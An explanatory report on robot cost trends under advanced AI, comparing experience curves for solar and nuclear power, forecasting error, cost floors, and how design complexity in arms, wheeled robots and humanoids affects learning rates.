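# Will AI-designed robots get cheaper like solar panels or dearer like nuclear plants?

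## The question and the measures it needs

Some technologies get cheaper as the world builds more of them, and others get more expensive. Factory-made solar panels are the best-known case of falling cost. A kilowatt of capacity cost about $10,000 in the early 1990s and about $250 in 2022, according to *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024). Nuclear power plants have often become more expensive. Liu, He and colleagues found in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (2025) that between the 1960s and the 2000s the cost of building them rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France, though it halved in China.

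Robots could get cheaper, like solar panels, or more expensive, like nuclear plants. A robot arm leaves the factory as a finished product, like a solar module, but the buyer then pays for engineering work to fit it to a particular plant and task, which looks more like a construction project. If AI systems become able to design and run robots, the cost of the machines would then limit how fast physical automation could spread.

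The usual comparison between solar and nuclear is not quite fair, for a reason that also applies to robots. Greentech Media objected that the solar figures in such charts are module prices while the nuclear figures cover the whole installed plant, and that a watt of nuclear capacity supplies about three times as much energy in a year as a watt of solar. The $250 above buys only the module. The other costs of a solar plant, including installation and permits, are called balance-of-system costs and can come to 3.5 times as much. They have also fallen by about 12% a year, the same rate as module costs, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026). So solar still gets cheaper and nuclear dearer when both figures include the full cost of building. The difference in energy per watt narrows solar's advantage at any given date but doesn't change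 the direction of either trend.

### The experience curve

The standard description of a falling cost is the experience curve, or Wright's law: unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made and not the output of one year. In symbols,

c(y) = c(1) × y^(−α)

where y is cumulative production, c(y) is the cost of a unit at that point, c(1) is the cost of the first unit, and α is an exponent that differs from one technology to another. Doubling y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), whatever the starting point. The learning rate, the percentage that each doubling takes off the cost, is therefore 1 − 2^(−α).

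Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* reports a learning rate of about 20% for solar modules, so 2^(−α) = 0.8 and α is about 0.32. At that rate, a unit that costs $100 at the start costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two, about $51 after three and about $10.74 after ten.

Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024. A technology with a small base gets through them quickly, since going from a thousand units to a million takes ten doublings and going from a million to a billion takes ten more. This is one reason young technologies can drop in cost so fast. The result also depends heavily on the learning rate:

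| Learning rate | α | Cost left after ten doublings | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 60% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 35% | 6.6 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 10.7% | 3.1 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| −10% | −0.14 | 259% | never |

The bottom row is a case of cost escalation, a sustained rise in real cost as builders gain experience. Most published learning rates lie between 5% and 40%, according to a 1984 survey cited in *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018), while minerals and fossil fuels have mostly shown no long-run fall in cost. The 5% to 40% range is too wide to be much use by itself, because ten doublings would remove about two-fifths of a robot's cost at the low end and nearly all of it at the high end.

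The law is named after Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1936 he published graphs of aeroplane cost against each plane's place in the production sequence, which formed straight lines on logarithmic scales. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his finding as a 20% fall in the person-hours needed for one more aircraft each time the total number built doubled. His evidence was thin by later standards, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one series and fewer than 40 in another, as Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*. Wright's explanation was that workers became more proficient, design changes disrupted them less often, set-up time was spread over more units, and better tooling let less skilled people do the job. The idea had already figured in military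 procurement for at least a decade, and Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve, as Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*.

Wright's conjecture was also narrower than what is now called Wright's law. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, it concerned a given model of aeroplane made in a given plant. The solar curve, by contrast, pools all the world's capacity. Anyone who draws a curve for robots has to choose between a narrow count and a pooled one. A firm whose cumulative output grows from 100 humanoids to 100,000 has doubled its own total about ten times. But if those humanoids use motors and gears that other manufacturers already make by the million, the same output adds only a fraction of one doubling to the cumulative production of those parts.

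### Price and production cost

Most outsiders see a robot's price but not what it costs to make, and the two can diverge for years in either direction. Shaw (2026) reports in *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* that Chinese manufacturers sold solar modules below the cost of production in 2024 and 2025, at $0.07 to $0.09 per watt. The ten largest solar firms lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*.

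Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, was in the opposite position. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that the company's humanoids sold for an average of 167,600 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, and Caixin Global (2026) puts the gross margin on them at 62.9% for the same months. These figures imply a production cost of roughly 62,000 yuan each, before research and overheads. A price war that wiped out the margin would cut the price by 63% without any improvement in manufacturing. At a 20% learning rate, production would have to double about four and a half times to lower the price that much, so a curve fitted to these prices would wrongly suggest rapid learning.

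Even inside the factory, labour hours and price can fall at very different rates. Mishina studied the Seattle plant where Boeing built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War. Direct labour per airframe fell by 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 for the first plane of the mass-produced version to $144,824 for the last. Part of the gap reflects improvements to the plane, but Mishina also notes that materials dominated the total cost, and faster work did not make them cheaper. Likewise, automating a robot factory's assembly line would not reduce the price of the motors and bearings it buys from outside.

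### Installed cost

Integration cost covers the tooling, programming, safety equipment, layout and testing needed to turn a purchased robot into a working installation. Installed cost is the price of the robot plus the cost of integration and any approvals the installation needs.

Integrating an industrial robot cost two to four times as much as the robot itself, according to Evans (2000), in *Open Architecture Controls*. The figure is old, but it illustrates how integration can limit the fall in installed cost. At a 20% learning rate, ten doublings of cumulative production would cut the robot's price by 89%. If integration costs stayed the same, installed cost would fall by only 18% to 30%, depending on where in Evans's range the installation started.

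Onshore wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the balance-of-system cost of a wind farm has not declined. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. They forecast about $8 for solar in 2050, because the costs of both the panels and the rest of the system have been falling. So installation costs may or may not fall along with the cost of the machine.

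Integration does not always add so much to the cost. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn tasks involving physical contact, puts the total system cost at about $60,000, including a robot that cost $30,000 in 2022 with its gripper and controller. The set-up needed no vision system, custom tooling or purpose-built cell, and *Models Matter* describes its allowance for extras as conservative compared with a full industrial deployment.

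### The cost of an hour's work

What an employer wants to know in the end is the cost of getting something done. A useful hour here means the amount of acceptable work that a person does in an hour, however long the machine takes over it. Energy analysts face the same problem when they turn the cost of a power plant into a cost per unit of electricity, and their formula carries over:

cost per useful hour = (installed cost × capital recovery factor + yearly running cost) ÷ useful hours per year

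The capital recovery factor is the share of the initial outlay that the owner must earn back each year to repay it, with a return, over the robot's life. Running cost includes maintenance, energy and the wages of anyone who must supervise the robot.

In a round-number example, a robot system costs $60,000 installed, half of it for the robot itself, and $5,000 a year to run. A five-year life and an 8% return require a capital recovery factor of about 25%, which brings the total yearly cost to $20,000. If the robot delivers 2,000 useful hours a year, each hour costs $10. Halving the robot's price lowers that to about $8. Doubling its working speed lowers the cost of what used to be an hour's work to $5, because the same yearly cost covers twice as much work. Better software can achieve this without any change to the hardware.

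Present robots have plenty of room to improve. In *Models Matter*, one arm running for 24 hours produced about 75% of what a person produces in an eight-hour shift, so it worked at a quarter of human speed. Slower work lengthens the time a robot takes to pay for itself. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, and calculates that it could pay for itself in six weeks. If installation doubles the cost to $60,000 and the robot works at a quarter of human speed, payback takes eight times as long, or about eleven months. Many firms would still accept that, but the estimate assumes no repairs, no supervision and enough work to fill every night.

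Raw speed can also understate a robot's output. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compared a factory robot with human workers in South Korea, where the law required a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of work. The robot was slower on each cycle, but its projected output overtook the human total after about an hour because it took no such breaks. A person still had to load and remove material every 12 to 15 minutes, while the robot paused or slowed down, and the cost of that help should be counted. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring cost per success, including failed attempts and a share of the training cost, and warns that leaving out human effort overstates how autonomous a robot is.

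### What advanced AI means

Advanced AI means AI that can do the cognitive work of human engineers, planners and machine operators at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, defines artificial general intelligence similarly but more broadly, as AI that can do the work humans can do "at a competitive cost". The narrower definition is enough for robots, and a system could meet it without being able to do the work of a lawyer or a babysitter. The definition includes cost because a manufacturer would have little reason to switch to an AI engineer that was more expensive than a human team.

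An AI-designed robot is one whose body, parts or production process was designed mainly by AI systems. A robot that people designed and AI only operates does not count. AI design can lower the cost of making the robot. AI operation can increase its useful hours and lower the cost of integration, which has included programming every motion in advance because conventional robot arms could not see or reason.

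As of late 2026, AI has advanced a long way in cognitive work. Systems produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Binder reported in August that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Language models can run robot arms and fly drones. Robots trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder still judged then that AI was not close to doing everything a human worker can, after trying and failing to automate his own job.

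### Four features that may decide the matter

Research on energy technologies suggests why some costs fall and others do not. In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with the journalist Roberts, the researchers Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt put most weight on design complexity and customisation, and also discussed the trouble with very large projects. Research on nuclear power adds regulation as another factor.

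Design complexity depends on how many other parts must change when one part changes. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but a wind turbine can collapse if only its blades are lengthened. Unit size, physical or financial, affects how often builders can improve a design, because an improvement to a huge plant has to wait until the next one is built. Customisation is the design and engineering work repeated for each site, user or task. Solar panels need little of it, while a plant that burns whatever biomass is available locally needs considerably more. Regulation sets the requirements for a machine and its installation. Liu and colleagues list changing rules among the causes of rising nuclear costs, and stable rules among the reasons China avoided those increases.

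In unit size, a robot is clearly closer to a solar panel than to a reactor. The other three measures are harder to judge, and the answer may differ between the robot and its installation. A humanoid sold unchanged to thousands of buyers needs little customisation, but giving it a heavier hand may require a stronger arm, a larger battery and new control software. A welding arm may be a standard catalogue item but work in a cell that engineers have to lay out again for each new car body.

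## How reliably past cost trends predict future costs

A learning rate summarizes how a technology's cost has changed in the past. Researchers use hindcasting to test whether it also predicts later costs. They pick a past date, fit a formula only to earlier data, forecast the costs that followed, and measure the error.

### Tests on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran this test on six formulas, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors and aluminium to beer. Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production. Moore's law, generalized from computer chips, has cost fall by a constant percentage each year regardless of output. Goddard's formula uses only the current year's output, on the theory that large-scale production lowers costs. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay,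 Wright's law combined with Goddard's formula, and Wright's law combined with Moore's.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of current output. The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fit past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

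Their forecast for household solar electricity shows how large the expected errors are. Using data up to 2009, they predicted a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges reflect the expected error and are not confidence limits, so the actual cost could well fall outside them.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a way to attach probabilities to such forecasts using only each technology's past costs, not its production. For 53 technologies, they fitted a trend to six years of data at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as their theory predicted. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few technologies had long enough records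 to test this well. Expert forecasts have sometimes been much worse. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise for Wright's law with 51 of the same technologies. Their forecasts used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than assuming a constant yearly decline.

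### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and nothing in later years cancels the shock. Let K be the typical size (standard deviation) of the shocks, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead. Then

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

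The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated trend, which is repeated in every year of the forecast. This second term becomes the larger one when the forecast covers more years than the historical record.

Lafond and colleagues derived the same expression for Wright's law when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. They also found that part of one year's shock tends to carry over into the next, and their estimate of this effect makes the variance about 1.37 times as large. The table below applies this version to a technology as volatile as solar modules (K = 0.145). Multiplying and dividing the central forecast by the factor shown gives the 95% range.

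| Years ahead | Factor with 40 past yearly changes | Factor with 5 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 28 |

A ten-year forecast based on five yearly cost changes is as uncertain as a twenty-year forecast based on forty. A long record can still support a useful forecast. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also found that technologies with faster cost declines had larger shocks, so the cost of a robot that got cheaper unusually fast would probably be harder to forecast than the table suggests.

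### Production or the passage of time

Wright's law and Moore's law give such similar forecasts because production itself usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, then y(t) = y(0) × e^(gt). Putting this into the experience curve, c = c(1) × y^(−α), gives

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−αgt)

which is a constant percentage decline per year. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the data bear it out. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate α at 0.380 and g at 0.318, so Wright's law implies a yearly decline of 0.121 in the logarithm of the price, or about 11%. The decline they measure directly from prices, without looking at production, is also 0.121.

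Ups and downs in yearly output would help to separate the two laws, but cumulative production smooths them out. A formula in the same paper implies that if output grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of the growth rate of output. Cumulative production therefore grows so steadily that it is almost indistinguishable from a time trend.

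The distinction matters when production departs from its old trend. Suppose a product has had solar's rates of cost decline and production growth, and a boom doubles the growth rate of its cumulative production. If production causes the whole decline, cost will now fall by about 21% a year and after ten years will be 9% of its starting level. If cost falls with time alone, the boom will make no difference, and cost will be 30% of its starting level. A boom in robot production can therefore speed up the decline in robot costs only to the extent that production causes it.

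A good fit to an experience curve doesn't prove that production experience lowers costs, because causation can also run the other way. Lower prices attract buyers, which increases production. A simple model by the economist William Nordhaus shows how this can mislead. Suppose that outside research cuts a product's cost by 5% a year and that its makers learn nothing from production. Demand grows by 10% a year even at constant prices, and each 1% cut in price adds another 1% to sales. Production then grows by about 15% a year. Plotting cost against production would wrongly suggest a learning rate of 21%, close to the figure for solar modules.

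### The wartime experiment

To separate the two causes, researchers need a period in which demand did not depend on price and production did not grow steadily. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American military production during the Second World War. Orders followed military needs, and a War Department review board noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output rose steeply, levelled off and then dropped.

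Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 vehicles in September 1943, four months after production began, and had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944. The labour needed for each vehicle kept falling anyway, so the scale of current output cannot have been the main reason it fell.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data: monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and contract price indices for branches of the War Department. In each they estimated how much of the fall in cost went with cumulative production and how much with time alone. Converted into learning rates, their results are:

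| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate if time is included | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

"Time" here covers any progress that would have happened even if no more of the product had been made, such as knowledge from other industries. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

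The three rows are not equally reliable. The labour data are the most detailed, but they leave out materials and equipment, and wartime factories were adding a lot of equipment. The unit costs come from only two dates per product. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the estimated effect of production disappears when the analysis includes a separate time trend for each branch of the War Department. The split between the effects of production and time also depends on guesses about how much of each product the country had made before the war, although the share due to time stays below about 70% under any plausible guess.

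Prices rose for Quartermaster goods such as clothing, which American industry had already made in large quantities before the war. Mishina's study of Boeing's Seattle plant also points the other way, since productivity there stopped growing when the plant scaled down production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find that pattern across their wider sample.

Still, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a curve fitted to peacetime data. If the half-and-half split held for the product with solar's figures, doubling the growth of cumulative production would raise the yearly fall in cost from 11% to about 17%, and 16% of the cost would remain after ten years. That gain is much smaller than the experience curve alone implies. The split may not apply to robots, because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs, whereas robot makers are still changing theirs. The study also could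 not separate learning on the job from research that grew along with production.

### Missing failures and early costs

The tests above cover a favourable selection of technologies. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which excluded products that failed sooner. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and maize, because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. Lafond and colleagues built on the same selection and warn of a strong sample bias.

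The error ranges therefore apply to technologies with a record of getting cheaper. A new kind of robot has no such record, and it could be among the one in five technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out. Their method uses no information about a technology's design, so it cannot identify these cases in advance.

A cost trend based on a few prototypes can mislead in either direction. Ouassou and colleagues note that experience curves apply only once a technology is on the market, and that cost may rise before then. Some energy modellers therefore hold cost constant until production passes a threshold. Progress can also be fast at this stage without showing up on the curve. Funk and Magee, cited by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, found substantial technical improvement before any commercial production had begun.

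### Cost floors

A cost floor is a level that production experience alone cannot push cost below. The simplest version divides the initial cost into a share s that falls with experience and a remainder that stays fixed:

c = c(0) × [(1 − s) + s × (y/y(0))^(−α)]

Suppose 70% of a robot's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production (a learning rate of 20%), and the other 30% never changes. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 14%, but the tenth cuts it by less than 5% because the fixed part by then makes up most of the total. A forecast that extended the initial 14% rate would put the cost after ten doublings at 22% of the original, when it would actually be 38%.

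A technology's overall learning rate can fall even if every part keeps getting cheaper. Ouassou and colleagues describe a study of electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. One component, the bipolar plates, had a learning rate of 18% and made up 51% of the initial cost of a cell. After a thousandfold increase in production, the plates' share had fallen to 24%, and parts with less room to improve made up more of the total.

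The history of coal power shows how a cost floor works. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the cost of coal power in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The price of coal fluctuated but had no long-run trend. For decades, power companies still reduced fuel costs by burning less coal per unit of electricity. The earliest plants converted under 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by about 1960 the average plant converted around a third. Average efficiency then stopped improving, so the price of coal became the main influence on fuel cost.

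The cost of building coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated from nearly 70 years of falling construction costs would have missed the reversal. Even if construction costs started falling again, the plants would still need fuel. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total cost of coal power and the plants at about another 40%, so if all other costs stayed the same, free plants would still leave the electricity at about 60% of its present cost. The motors, metals and electricity that a robot needs could similarly limit how far its cost can fall, though motors are manufactured goods and may get cheaper too.

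Since the 1980s, the average cost of solar power has fallen about a hundredfold and that of onshore wind about tenfold, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, but wind may be approaching a cost floor. Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-Based Macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* that the same work projects that the cost of wind will fall slowly toward a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, reaching $43 in 2050, while the cost of solar falls to between $3 and $15.

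Recent figures fit this forecast poorly. *Renewable power generation costs 2025* gives a global average for 2025 of $33 for onshore wind, already below the estimated floor, and $44 for solar, unchanged from the year before. The two sources may calculate cost differently, and one year of data cannot refute a forecast for 2050, but an estimated floor is also a forecast and can be wrong.

Baumgärtner and Farmer found that a country's balance-of-system costs tend to return towards the global level over about five to seven years. If robot installation costs behave similarly, an unusually cheap or expensive national market will be a poor guide to long-run costs.

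### A product with only a few years of sales

If a robot costs $30,000 to make and has five yearly cost changes on record, with the same trend and volatility as solar modules, the central forecast for its cost in ten years is about $9,000. The 95% range is about $1,500 to $55,000, so the robot could also get much more expensive. With forty yearly changes on record, the range would narrow to about $2,800 to $29,000.

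Even the wider range is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate of the cost's volatility, which is based on only five changes. Including that uncertainty raises the ten-year factor from about 6 to about 13.

A production boom also adds uncertainty, because an error in the estimated learning rate compounds with every doubling of cumulative production. In the formula of Lafond and colleagues, if cumulative production grows twice as fast in future as it did during the record, the τ²/m part of the variance quadruples. With five past changes and known volatility, the ten-year factor then rises from about 6 to about 23. A boom as large as advanced AI might cause would lower the central forecast and make it much less reliable.

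The learning rate also depends on where the count of past production begins. If a maker's cumulative output grows from 1,000 robots to 10,000 while unit cost falls by 30%, the learning rate is about 10%. But if the count should include 4,000 similar machines that other makers had already built, cumulative production has grown only from 5,000 to 14,000, and the same fall in cost gives a learning rate of 21%. Including earlier units can double the estimated rate for a new product, though it hardly changes the estimate for a mature one.

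Adding more explanatory variables is unlikely to help, since Lafond and colleagues note that fitting more than one parameter to a short series often makes forecasts worse. Forecasting the cost of each part of a robot separately is more promising. Energy modellers already do this for fuel-cell cars, which share batteries and electric drives with battery cars and so benefit from the production of both. A robot's batteries, chips and standard motors have longer cost records from other industries. For new parts and assembly work, the best starting point is the range of cost outcomes across many technologies, including those that never got cheaper.

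## Design complexity and modularity

A new kind of robot has no cost history, but engineers can study its design before the first unit goes on sale. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model that links a technology's learning rate to how its parts depend on each other.

### A model of trial and error

The model describes a product as n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a production process. Each component has a cost, and these add up to the cost of the product. A change to one component also changes the cost of any that depend on it. In the simplest version, every component affects d components, counting itself. Progress consists of repeating four steps:

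1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components that a change to it would affect, including the component itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the cluster's old total, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

A factory might, for example, use a conveyor belt instead of a forklift to move boxes across a room. If the belt is cheaper but needs sturdier boxes, the factory keeps it only if the saving exceeds the extra cost of the boxes.

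Suppose no component affects any other (d = 1), and a new version of a component is equally likely to cost anything between zero and some maximum. When the current version costs 10% of the maximum, a new one has a 10% chance of being cheaper, and at 5% of the maximum the chance falls to 5%. Improvements get harder to find as the cost falls, and halving the cost requires doubling the total number of attempts, which gives an experience curve with a learning rate of 50%.

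Progress is much slower when components depend on each other. If four linked components each cost 10% of the maximum, their new costs must add up to less than the old total, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. Once the costs have halved, the chance falls to one-sixteenth of that.

The general result is

α = 1/(γd*)

where α is the exponent of the experience curve. The term γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part: the chance of finding a version cheaper than c is proportional to c^γ when c is small. With γ = 1, halving a part's cost halves the chance of improving it again, and with γ = 2 it quarters that chance. The term d* is the design complexity, which equals d if every component affects the same number of others. Only the product of the two matters for the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−α):

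| γd* | α | Learning rate | Multiple of past attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13% | 32 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 |

A value of 3 gives roughly the learning rate of solar modules. No value gives a negative rate, because the fourth step rejects every change that raises cost. In this model, complexity can almost stop costs from falling, but it can't make them rise, so nuclear power's rising costs must have another cause, such as a safety rule that builders must follow even when it makes the plant more expensive.

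These learning rates apply to each doubling of attempts, while an experience curve's learning rate applies to each doubling of cumulative production. The two match only if attempts grow in proportion to that production. McNerney and colleagues note that investment, research spending or time might be a better measure of effort.

### Part counts and bottlenecks

The number of parts does not appear in the formula for α. It does appear in the full equation for cost after t attempts,

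c(t) = c(0) × (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

because t₀ is proportional to n. A product with ten times as many parts, each affecting the same number of others, needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same percentage cut in cost. In the long run, though, each further doubling of attempts takes off the same percentage from both products.

In real products, some parts are more connected than others. Engineers can improve a part by redesigning it, or as a by-product of redesigning another part that affects it. Either way, they must redesign a cluster, which is one part and everything it affects. The easiest way to improve a part is through the smallest cluster that would do it, and d* is the size of the largest of these smallest clusters across all parts. A single part with no easy route therefore sets the long-run learning rate of the whole product, and engineers call such a part a bottleneck.

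McNerney and colleagues simulated this with designs of seven components and γ = 1. In one design, four components tied for slowest, each with a smallest cluster of two. Their improvements averaged out, and cost fell fairly steadily at a learning rate of 29%. In another, a single component was slowest, with a smallest cluster of four. It came to make up most of the cost, the average learning rate dropped to 16%, and long periods without progress alternated with rare large cuts. A bottleneck therefore makes future costs higher and harder to predict. It can also be hard to detect in early data, while faster-improving components still make up most of the cost.

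### Limits of the model

The model's search is random and has no memory. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer, who knows some engineering and learns from past designs, should do better. For example, a designer who can calculate how a new motor will affect the frame does not have to try frames at random. Directed search might speed up progress most on complicated designs, which would weaken the link between complexity and the learning rate.

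The model also keeps the connections between parts fixed, while engineers often redesign products to remove them. Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation who commented on the work for MIT News in 2011, concluded that research money should go to simplifying existing technologies as well as inventing new ones. Advanced AI might help with either the search or the simplifying. The model has no cost floor, since any part can in principle become almost free.

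The formula is hard to test because nobody has a good way to measure γ on its own. The value of d* also depends on whether engineers list whole systems, such as "electrical system", or individual parts. Jessika Trancik, one of the model's four developers, told MIT News that it was most useful for comparing technologies "whose components are similar, but whose design complexity is different". Her group still had to check it against data on many products.

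Later evidence fits the general idea but doesn't test the equation. Haas (2022) reviewed the costs of solar panels, concentrated solar power, wind and nuclear energy, and found that modularity and uniform design were essential for high learning rates. But these technologies also differ in size and regulation, so the comparison can't show how much modularity contributed. The equation is therefore better for ranking robot designs than for calculating a learning rate from a parts list.

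### Upgrading one part

In the interview with Roberts, Tobias Schmidt suggested a quick way to judge complexity without mapping every connection. His test is whether upgrading one part would require changing many others, and whether the designers would know how to change them. Engineers can't safely lengthen a wind-turbine blade on its own, so in the model's terms it has a large cluster, while a phone battery has a small one. Schmidt places cars alongside wind turbines, as more complex than solar modules but less so than nuclear plants.

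The phone battery is easy to upgrade because its voltage is a fixed interface. Modularity means dividing the whole product this way, so that a change in one part does not force changes in others. If a fixed interface let engineers redesign three parts at a time instead of ten, the learning rate in the model would rise from 7% to 21% (with γ = 1).

Fixed interfaces also rule out improvements that require redesigning several parts together. According to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), the Chinese carmaker BYD made 50% better use of the space in its battery packs by changing the packaging geometry, which gave cars with a cheap, low-density battery chemistry enough range for ordinary drivers.

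### Complexity in the factory

A product with a simple design can still have a complicated production process. A solar module has few parts but takes hundreds of manufacturing steps, and Schmidt told Roberts that most of the innovation happened in those steps. Manufacturers learned to slice silicon thinner and to handle the wafers faster with less waste. A stone axe takes perhaps five steps, so there is little to improve. Schmidt said early results from his work with Abhishek Malhotra and the machine-learning researcher Lynn Kaack suggested that a high learning rate requires some complexity in manufacturing. They had not yet published the work, and he gave no figures.

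Battery data show a similar pattern. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) reports high learning rates for cathode materials and cell assembly, which both involve a lot of processing. Metal foils have the lowest rates, and graphite anodes fall in between. The study suggests that manufacturing complexity may explain the differences, but a few battery components are weak evidence for a general rule.

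The McNerney model doesn't predict this pattern, because extra steps in that model only delay progress. Cost floors may explain it. Much of a foil's cost is probably the metal, and experience making foil doesn't make metal cheaper. An elaborate process adds other costs, which manufacturers can learn to remove.

Having many production steps helps only if the manufacturer can improve them more or less separately. Strain-wave gears, the compact gears in many robot joints, are a discouraging example. Making them takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment and cutting to within microns. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the leading maker, HarmonicDrive, took decades to perfect the process. Its Chinese competitor LeaderDrive sometimes charges a third as much, but after more than 20 years, many in the industry still consider its gears less reliable.

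### Arms, wheels and legs

An industrial arm does fairly well on Schmidt's test. It stands on a fixed base and draws mains power, so it carries no battery. Its gears multiply the motor's turning force (torque) 30 to 200 times, so modest motors can swing a whole car body. A heavier wrist motor puts more load on the elbow and shoulder, but the effect goes no further than the fixed base. The tool is even easier to change, because arms generally end in a standard mounting plate.

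A wheeled robot has to carry its battery, so extra weight shortens its running time. But its wheels hold it up without motor power, and a heavier battery low in the base can make it steadier. An arm on a wheeled base affects the rest of the design mainly through its power use and the risk of tipping over.

In a legged humanoid, the motors hold up the whole body, including their own weight. If each added kilogram requires another half-kilogram of motor, battery and frame to support it, that half-kilogram requires a further quarter, and so on, until the robot is two kilograms heavier. If each added kilogram required only 0.2 kilograms of support, as it might on wheels, the robot would end up 1.25 kilograms heavier.

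Heat also makes the parts of a humanoid depend on each other. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and its windings produce heat in proportion to the square of that current. Holding twice the load with the same joint therefore produces about four times the heat. Replacing 100:1 gears with 10:1 gears requires about ten times the torque from the motor, so the same motor would give off about a hundred times the heat.

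Unitree accepted this problem to keep its joints simple. They combine a large motor with ordinary gears, at ratios of at most about 20:1. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that such joints can be up to 80% cheaper than strain-wave joints. The early G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid, overheated as a result. It could hold 2 or 3 kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes and then typically needed half an hour to recover. By mid-2026 it could carry 5 kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes. These are analysts' estimates, and Knuhtsen and colleagues had no data from endurance tests.

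A bigger arm motor would have put more weight on the legs and drawn more power from the battery. The improvements that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe affect less of the robot. They include motors that turn more smoothly and so waste less current, denser copper windings with less resistance, and, from October 2025, active cooling around the pelvis. So although a humanoid's parts are tightly connected, engineers can still find valuable changes that leave most of the robot alone.

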